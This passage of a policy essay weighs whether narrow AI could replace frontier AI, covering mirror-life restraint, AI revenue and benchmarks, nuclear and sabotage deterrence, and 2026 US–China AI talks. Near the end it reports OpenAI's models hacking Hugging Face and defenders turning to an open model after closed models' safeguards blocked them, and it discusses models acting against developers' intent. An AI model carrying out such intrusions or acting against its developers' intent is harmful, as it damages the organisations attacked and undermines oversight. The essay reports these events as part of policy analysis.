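People's views on making a mirror ribosome do not simply follow from how dangerous they think mirror life is. Ellington, who is not much worried about mirror life, told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody made one, but he could accept its use in manufacturing if nobody ever put it into a cell.

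The timing of any rule is also in dispute. Zhu would wait until someone has built an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build and there would still be time to regulate. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting offers little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to contain the first success. Their argument is stronger for the organism, since banning its creation today would give up almost nothing, but Zhu's is stronger for the ribosome, where an early ban would give up something people could use.

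The lawyer Alta Charo warned the workshop about badly drafted bans. Some 1990s bans on human cloning also covered ordinary laboratory work because legislators had not defined cloning properly. She added that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. The warning in *Science* includes such a criterion, compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but it does not describe an experiment that could provide this evidence.

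### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Most of the decisions so far have been voluntary. In 2025 participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the main findings of the 2024 analysis, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though Charo pointed out that nothing would enforce it.

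Research funders have more direct influence. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other funders in the United States have said they will not pay for work towards mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, didn't go as far, but added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. According to United Nations University, a March 2026 brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

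Ireland, writing in February 2026, found no sign of a binding moratorium, and in July Kalra and colleagues were still urging the United States to begin work on legislation and treaties. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. A rival's mirror bacteria would endanger the rival too, so the fear of falling behind should be weaker here than with most weapons. Some fear would remain, because a government might believe it could control the organism and use it as a weapon.

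*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Two people who co-wrote the 2024 warning say in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research with that aim has stopped.

### Replacing a fuel and forgoing an organism

The American government spent decades developing low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel for reactors that already existed. Their operators had experiments under way and licences for a particular core, so each conversion was a separate engineering project, and some are still unfinished after more than 45 years. By contrast, nobody depends on mirror bacteria. Giving them up has meant abandoning a few research projects and some scientists' long-held ambitions, and those scientists stopped pursuing them within a few years of first hearing the concerns.

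The early date also makes the loss harder to judge. A reactor operator can calculate how much a new fuel will reduce neutron output, but nobody can measure the output of a factory organism that has not been built. Some of the people who now call its benefits limited spent years hoping to build it, which makes their judgement more credible. Zhu has the opposite interest, since his laboratory makes mirror molecules and is trying to build the ribosome.

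Biologists who were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria in 2019 changed their minds because their view of the danger changed. Chemists had made the first mirror protein in 1992, so a basic form of the substitute, chemical synthesis, already existed. Having another way to make the molecules probably made the decision to forgo the bacteria easier to accept, particularly for researchers who could carry on with most of their work.

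Their restraint has also not really been tested, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium today. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that artificial intelligence may lower some of the technical barriers, so the test could come sooner than expected. If chemists can make large mirror proteins cheaply by then, a drug company will have little reason to use mirror bacteria to produce them, but if a single protein still takes four years, the company may ask for an exemption.

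## What frontier AI is wanted for and how much of it narrow AI supplies

Biologists wanted mirror bacteria for only a few purposes, and chemists could already achieve some of them by other means. People want frontier AI for far more purposes, from updating customer records to curing diseases. Narrow AI may be an excellent substitute in some of these uses and useless in others, so its value as a substitute depends on which uses matter most.

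### Who wants what, and who pays

*Satisf-AI*, an essay in favour of narrow AI, divides the demand for frontier AI into inventions, tasks and decisions. Its author thinks that simple, specialised systems could meet much of the demand for the first two, but concedes that decisions would be the hardest to cover without powerful general AI.

Companies sell all three together. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advertises one model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching a topic, analysing scientific data, creating websites and testing software. Governments have similar hopes for AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Many governments also want AI for their armed forces.

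Investors are betting partly on something customers cannot buy yet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

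Customers already pay a great deal for existing frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion.

Much of this money probably comes from software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. An earlier analysis, described in eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, put coding at 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Outside Claude's separate coding tool, however, only a sixth of conversations produce code, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). About a third produce written work such as reports, and another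 third produce explanations or advice.

These shares count conversations, and some conversations are worth much more than others. Anthropic measures the computing each conversation needs in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Businesses that connect to Claude directly pay by the token, so coding makes up a larger share of revenue than of conversations. People who don't write code bring in less. Those with business accounts average under $75 a month (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026).

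Claude is especially popular with programmers, so other companies' revenue may depend less on coding. Customers also expect to use AI for more of their work. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, over a third thought that within a year AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks. Nearly 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the general public may expect less.

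### Protein structures, weather and driving

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold, a narrow system, could predict most shapes accurately from their amino acid sequences, and the company later published some 200 million predictions for free.

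General models are still far behind specialised ones at predicting protein shapes. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged a TM-score of 0.38 in the company's own tests, against 0.93 for the specialised predictor ESMFold2. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. A score below 0.5 usually means the predicted overall fold is wrong, so the general model's typical answer would be of little use to a biologist.

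Narrow biology models can do more than predict shapes. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of what such models have learned, describes some that predict the effects of mutations without training on mutation data. Researchers have used others to improve antibody binding and to find possible drug targets for a heart muscle disease, and experiments then supported those targets. But developing a medicine also requires people to choose a disease, design trials and interpret conflicting results, and no single narrow model does all of that.

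Weather forecasting is a simpler case, because the customer wants the same kind of prediction every day. In tests published in 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, while the conventional method needs a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. These models still take their starting conditions from the conventional system, and they may do worse on record-breaking weather because they learn from past weather. Neither weakness gives forecasters a reason to want a general-purpose model.

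Driving is harder, since almost anything can appear on a road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Waymo compares the number of crashes per mile in which anyone reported an injury with an estimated human rate for the same cities. It bases this estimate on police records and adjusts it for the many minor human crashes that nobody reports.

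The difference is too large for small errors in the human estimate to explain. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would compare better. The analysis is also weak evidence about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would be only about three over the distance Waymo covered, and chance could easily double or halve such a small number.

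Waymo's cars also have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. They were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo could therefore replace many human taxi drivers without using a chatbot, though not yet on every road.

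### Mathematics, protein design and robots

A few years ago the best AI systems for mathematics were narrow. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also sells for filling in forms, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%.

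That same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. Mathematicians check such proofs with narrow software, but this software cannot discover them, so it is not currently a substitute for the models that find them.

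The evidence on protein design is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presents laboratory results from November 2026. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to attach to chosen spots on five human proteins. It worked out the shapes by reasoning and writing code. Then a narrow model, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including 18 on one target and only one on another.

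For comparison, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two experiments had different targets, so the gap does not prove that RFdiffusion is better. The general model also had help from narrow models in reaching 10.9%, because they had removed the less promising designs beforehand.

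GPT-6 models did better when they started from something that already worked. Of 182 redesigned antibody fragments for one target, 128 (70%) attached to it. But attaching to a target is only an early requirement for a drug, and OpenAI has not published data on potency or toxicity.

On computer tests, the general models sometimes easily beat specialised ones. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at docking (predicting how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits into a protein), while the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50%. That gap overstates the lead over narrow AI, because AlphaFold 3 scored about 76% on a version of the same test in 2024. OpenAI also warns that its models may have memorised some answers, since the structures were public. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that new versions of Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial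 proteins more accurately than specialised networks did.

| Task | Narrow system | General system | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape (TM-score) | ESMFold2: 0.93 | OpenAI's best internal model: 0.38 | Narrow |
| Designing a protein around a required feature, on a computer | RFdiffusion: 27.8% | OpenAI's latest internal model: 43.7% | General |
| Docking, on the PoseBusters test | DiffDock-L: 50% | GPT-6.2: 93% | General |
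| Designing small proteins that attach in the laboratory | RFdiffusion: 19% | GPT-6.2 with help from narrow models: 10.9% | Narrow, but with different targets |
| Selecting objects with a two-armed robot | Conventional control software: 30% | GPT-6 Astra: 90% | General |

The last row comes from *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026). Robot control once seemed likely to remain a job for narrow AI, because language models learn mostly from text. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a controller trained for the job.

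Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a camera and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and objects. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. The test included no specialised robot model for comparison, and a simulation leaves out some of the difficulties of real hardware.

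Results on real robots are similar. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test in which two-armed robots attempted each of 16 tasks 30 times. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one ranking, where general language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every model designed for robots.

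Language models that control robots are also slow and expensive. Toropov's robot cost about $5 per attempt and needed adjustments to cope with the model's delays. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on MIT's website, warns that language models may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. A factory that makes the same movement a million times a year will probably keep its old robot arm, even though a general model can do many more things.

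### Why companies sell one system for everything

A general model is attractive even when a narrow one is better at each task, because someone has to pay for every narrow system separately. Suppose that a narrow system costs $10 million to develop. A general model costs $5 billion, plus $1 million to adapt it to each use. For *n* uses, in millions of dollars, the general model is cheaper when

*5,000 + n < 10n*

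which is true once there are more than about 555 uses. The exact figures are invented, but companies can recover an enormous development cost only by spreading it over a great many uses.

The calculation matters even more for small uses. If a task is worth $3 million, nobody will build a $10 million system for it, but adapting a general model for $1 million is worthwhile. So narrow AI may never be built for some tasks it could do perfectly well. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks accounted for only 19% of Claude's chat traffic, down from 24% three months earlier, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Even perfect narrow substitutes for all ten would have left more than four-fifths of that traffic without a substitute.

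Buyers of frontier AI also don't have to know in advance what they will need. A roboticist quoted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that teaching a robot a specialised skill means guiding it through the task hundreds of times and training a model on the recordings. The language models in Artificial Analysis's test had five practice attempts and often failed. Still, a household or small workshop with a new job every day could not collect hundreds of demonstrations for each one.

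Narrow systems have the advantage when a task is common and changes little. Suppose a company could spend $500,000 on a narrow system that costs 5 cents per run, or pay nothing in advance for a general model that costs $5 per run. The narrow system becomes cheaper after 500,000 ÷ 4.95, or about 101,000 runs. If the general model's price falls by 40%, to $3, that rises to about 169,000 runs. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Each fall in price therefore leaves fewer tasks for which a narrow system is worth building.

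Generality has drawbacks for the buyer too. Anthropic's filing warns of wrong answers, changing limits on use, and the retirement of older models that customers have built their work on. A hospital that owns a narrow system for reading scans can keep using it as long as it likes. Specialising a general model can also damage its other abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model to produce protein structures with the help of a specialised component. The model's score on 350 general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, about 25 fewer correct answers. This loss may be smaller in larger models.

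### Where office software fits in

Narrow programs such as spreadsheets and translation software have done some office work for decades. In June 2026 Anthropic rated how many decisions people left to Claude on different tasks. Calculations, translations and short answers required the fewest, while apps, games and presentations required some of the most. The ratings are only a rough guide to what narrow AI could do, but a task with few decisions is easier to specify in advance and so easier to give to a specialised program.

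Tasks that involve more decisions also tend to use more computing, which weakens the argument that narrow AI could replace frontier AI. Conversations about work from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about work from the worst-paid third. There are many exceptions. For example, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Still, if token use is a fair guide to what customers pay for, narrow tools cover the cheaper part of office work better than the expensive part.

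An older general model would often be a closer substitute for frontier AI than narrow AI would. On a test of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in roughly 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes. A company that lost access to the frontier could keep doing most of these tasks with last year's model, but they would take nearly twice as long.

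### Narrow products made from general models

Many products that look narrow run on a general model. Rijo lists products that companies build on Claude, including a retailer's customer service bot and a reporting tool for an advertising agency. Shoppers may see a program that only answers questions about deliveries, but the retailer did not have to train it from scratch. If Anthropic withdrew the underlying model, the bot would stop working.

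Other developers change the model itself. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins. OpenAI made it by further training a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o on protein data. The result has a narrow purpose and runs without GPT-4o, but OpenAI still had to build a general model first. Even Waymo has said that it used Google's general model Gemini to train a part of its driving system that helps cars understand rare scenes.

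This makes it hard to tell what would remain if companies stopped building frontier AI. AlphaFold would be unaffected, because its developers trained it on protein data. GPT-4b micro would still work, though its successors might improve more slowly. The delivery bot could switch to an older general model if one were still available, but it would have no model to run on if a ban covered older models too. Counting the narrow products on sale therefore overstates how much narrow AI could do without general AI.

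General AI also depends on narrow AI, as OpenAI's protein experiment showed. A general model that uses ESMFold2 to predict a protein's shape gets an accurate answer it could not have produced itself. Better narrow tools can therefore make frontier AI more valuable, so a funder who pays for narrow AI hoping to replace general AI may end up improving both. Similarly, biocontrol products in Brazil and Argentina can help chemical pesticides last.

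### Automating research

Narrow systems already automate parts of research, such as predicting a molecule's shape or choosing which experiment to run next. *Satisf-AI* proposes expanding this, with simple algorithms selecting experiments on a large scale while human researchers direct the search. That could produce many inventions, but people would still have to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an unexpected result calls for different ones.

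Narrow AI is the poorest substitute for frontier AI when companies want to automate AI research. They need a system that can read papers, form ideas, write code, run experiments and explain the results. Narrow tools for these steps would need a coordinator, and one that did the job well would itself be close to a general model.

However, much of the demand for automated AI research exists only because companies are competing to build frontier AI. A company that stopped competing would no longer need to automate this research. The loss would be the value of the better models the research would have produced, and adding the value of automating it would count the same benefit twice. A company that stopped alone would also lose ground to its rivals, and narrow AI could not make up for that if the rivals were improving their general models faster.

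### Use by use

| Use | Does frontier AI earn money from it now? | How much narrow AI covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Little | Fully, together with conventional forecasting systems |
| Predicting protein shapes | Little | Almost fully |
| Driving | Little; specialised companies sell the rides | Fully on many city streets, partly elsewhere |
| Designing proteins and medicines | Some, mostly in expectation | Partly |
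| Physical work by robots | Little so far | Partly: repetitive tasks, but not new ones |
| Finding mathematical proofs | Some, as part of general subscriptions | Hardly at all, though narrow software checks them |
| Writing software | Yes, probably more than any other single use | Partly: testing and simple completion, but not whole projects |
| Office work | Yes | Partly: calculation, translation and fixed procedures |
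| Advice and decisions | Yes, as part of general subscriptions | Hardly at all for open-ended questions |
| Automating AI research | Not as a separate product; investors expect it to pay later | Individual steps, but not the whole |

Narrow AI is the best substitute for frontier AI in the uses where frontier AI earns the least. Losing GPT-6 would barely affect forecasters and structural biologists, but it would affect programmers right away.

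How much narrow AI could replace therefore depends on where someone expects frontier AI's future value to come from. Suppose that software, office work and advice make up 70 of a total value of 100, and science and driving make up 30. If narrow AI can do 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, it supplies 14 + 24 = 38, and giving up frontier AI means a loss of 62 before any switching costs. If the first group is instead worth 30 and the second 70, narrow AI supplies 6 + 56 = 62 and the loss is 38. Current revenue looks more like the first case. Someone who hopes mainly for new medicines and safer roads is closer to the second. But general models are already improving at protein design, and narrow systems have to keep up with them to keep supplying the same share.

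## Whether a state could do without frontier AI for its security

Even if narrow AI could do all the civilian work that people want from frontier AI, a government might want frontier AI because a rival could have it. When the United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, its nuclear arsenal could still deter a large germ attack. A state that gave up frontier AI would need some other way to deter a rival from using it in an attack.

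### What governments expect from frontier AI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively for the United States to remain the strongest military power. It also warns that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons development, and calls for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

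The Pentagon published an AI strategy in January 2026. One project would use AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons in hours instead of years. The Pentagon also wants to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which suggests it would not be satisfied with last year's models. It accepts some risk that the models will not do quite what their developers intended, because it considers moving too slowly a greater risk.

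These documents are better evidence of officials' hopes than of the models' abilities. China's government has published less about its military plans for frontier AI, although it has predicted in defence papers for years that AI will change how wars are fought.

In cyber operations, governments want frontier AI for defence as well as attack. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, the United States cannot safely stop developing frontier AI while China continues.

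### Relying on nuclear weapons

A state whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike can do terrible damage to any invader, however good the invader's AI is. It might therefore let a rival lead in AI and still feel safe from conquest. For this to work, the state must recognise an attack, the rival must believe the state would retaliate, and enough of the state's weapons must survive for it to do so.

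Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion because an invasion is easy to recognise and a nuclear reply to it is believable. A rival's use of AI to steal military secrets or develop better conventional weapons is not easy to recognise, and a threat to answer it with nuclear weapons would not be believable. In the 1980s British ministers doubted that a nuclear threat would deter even a gas attack, and a threat to start a nuclear war because another country had trained a model would be much harder to believe.

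Whether a state's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike is disputed. Better AI might help a rival find missile submarines and mobile launchers, or intercept the missiles it failed to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would soon make such a strike possible. An attacker would have to succeed almost completely. If a state has 200 hidden warheads and the attacker destroys 95% of them, ten are left, enough to destroy several cities. The defender can also add decoys or move its launchers more often.

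This is a good reason to think nuclear weapons would keep deterring invasion for some time. But a government that merely feared for its arsenal might build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner. And most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that alone controlled such a system might dominate the others, and one that lost control of it might endanger them all. They therefore expected rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce it. They called this standoff Mutual Assured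 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The proposal is partly a prediction. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarises it as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will stop the rival by force. If that is correct, a state that could prevent others from having the most advanced AI would not need it for its own safety.

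*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a threat requires. Each side has to know which activity would provoke a response and be able to tell when the other is doing it. One possible red line is training a model with a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the damage must be large enough to change the other side's decision. There must also be enough time to respond between the other side crossing the line and gaining the dangerous capability.

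A visible red line may be the hardest of these to arrange. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop frontier development, notes that the proposal depends on some stage of progress being both visible and early enough for intervention to prevent AI that is smarter than humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were particularly worried about the stage at which AI does AI research without people. But companies are automating that research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a rival can see that they have crossed the line.

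The threat also has to be very reliable. Suppose a government expects to gain 100 by finishing its project and to lose 50 if a rival disables it. It will stop only if it thinks the chance of being disabled is above two-thirds, the point at which the expected gain, 100 × 1/3, equals the expected loss, 50 × 2/3. The rival has to notice the project, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a probability of 70%, the chance of all three is about 34%, so the government continues. Each step would need a probability of about 87% for the combined chance to reach two-thirds. A nuclear threat can deter at much lower odds because an attacker would lose far more in a nuclear war than it could hope to gain. A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, but sabotage does less damage.

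The example also assumes that sabotage ends the project for good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours cooperation and deterrence over a race, expects deterrence to slow AI down but not to halt it permanently. A delay could still be valuable if it gave people time to make AI safer or to negotiate. The paper also warns that sabotage could lead to war. If developers protected their projects well enough against covert interference, rivals could only threaten open military attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

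Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects the proposal. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states are likely to make these threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the threats more stable. The original proposal suggested that governments explain in advance how they would respond to each step, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

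If states are going to threaten each other whatever anyone recommends, it is better that they do so under agreed rules. This argument answers the objection that such threats are dangerous better than it answers the objection that they would fail. Even if threats are inevitable, that is no evidence that they work, and a government deciding whether to give up frontier AI needs to know that its own threat would.

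A state that gave up frontier AI might also lose the ability to carry out the threat. To do so, it would have to find out what a well-defended rival was doing, and intelligence and cyber operations are among the things governments most want frontier AI for.

### Narrow defences

Many military jobs are specific enough for narrow AI, such as recognising vehicles in satellite images, guiding a drone or intercepting a missile. A state could try to build a good narrow system for each threat and do without a general one. But it would have to know the threats in advance, and its systems would have to improve as fast as the attacks.

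Cybersecurity is a difficult test of whether a state could do without frontier AI, because attackers look for flaws nobody has thought of. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. The systems were narrow products, but they relied on general language models from commercial developers. Under a ban on frontier AI, they could have kept using the models they had, but attackers elsewhere would have moved on to better ones.

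Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A defender with an older model finds and repairs 80 of them, while an attacker with a newer model can find 95. The repairs make the attacker's work harder, but at least 15 of the flaws the attacker can find remain unrepaired, and a single one may be enough to break in.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports an attack in which the defenders needed a general model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open model from China.

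Delangue's account suggests that defenders can sometimes manage with a model that is merely good and available. It gives little support to the idea that narrow AI would be enough, and it comes from someone whose company depends on open models.

Narrow systems look more promising where physics limits the attacker. A missile takes the same path whoever designed it, and an interceptor does not need to process language. Narrow systems would also be easier to combine with nuclear deterrence, which covers the largest attacks and leaves them to handle smaller ones. In intelligence analysis and weapons research, narrow systems can do individual steps, as in civilian science, but officials want agents that can connect the steps.

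### Limiting both sides

A mutual limit would reduce the need for a military substitute, because neither side would have the advantage the other feared. Whether governments would keep to the limit depends on what each would gain by cheating.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI competition could be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

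Suppose a country values its own leadership of the surviving world at 100, its rival's at 40, a shared order at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33 |

If the rival holds back, the country gets 63 by holding back too and 50 by racing. If the rival races, the country gets 33 by racing and 16 by holding back. Each side therefore needs confidence that the other will hold back more than it needs a punishment for cheating.

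The result depends on believing the danger is large. If the chance of extinction is 5% whoever builds superintelligence, and 1% if both countries go slowly, a country's payoff is 95 if it races alone and about 69 if both hold back. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be slightly better off if neither raced than if both did. Carlsmith acknowledges that one side may think the danger is not real and race anyway. Evidence about the risk could therefore help secure a mutual limit as much as any inspection arrangement.

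Both sides would still need to detect cheating early enough to respond. The treaty banning germ weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Frontier AI is easier to monitor in one respect, since it needs large numbers of advanced chips from a specialized supply chain. But software improvements are harder to see, and a limit that was adequate one year might permit a dangerous system the next.

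Carlsmith also worries that an international limit could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or let authoritarian governments get ahead. He still wants governments to develop the ability to slow AI development, and thinks even a temporary delay could help.

Countries might also use force to enforce a limit. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium that countries would defend with military force if necessary. A threat to enforce an agreed rule has an advantage over the threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because the target has already accepted the limit. But it carries the same danger of war if the target doubts that anyone will act.

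### What the United States and China said in 2026

The Chinese and American governments first held official talks on AI in 2024 and resumed them in 2026, but neither has agreed to limit how capable AI becomes. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection would be high on the agenda. Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared falling behind.

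American officials have sent mixed signals. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of his summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. That week, however, Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

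At the summit, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A White House fact sheet announced the same two commitments but called AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

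Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. The first version would cover an AI system's choice of a single target, but the second might not.

China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

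| Commitment or claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| AI should remain under human control | China, in writing |
| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, in an interview |
| Limit on the capability of AI systems | Neither government |

Even if Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep developing it as fast as they like. He said that their competition would not affect the agreement. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. These restrictions may slow China down, but they are meant to preserve the American lead rather than remove the need for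 it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries start with rules everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then learn to verify each other's promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. One company's promise does little to reassure a foreign government, but it weakens the claim that no competitor can ever slow down.

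### Whether a lead in AI resembles a germ arsenal

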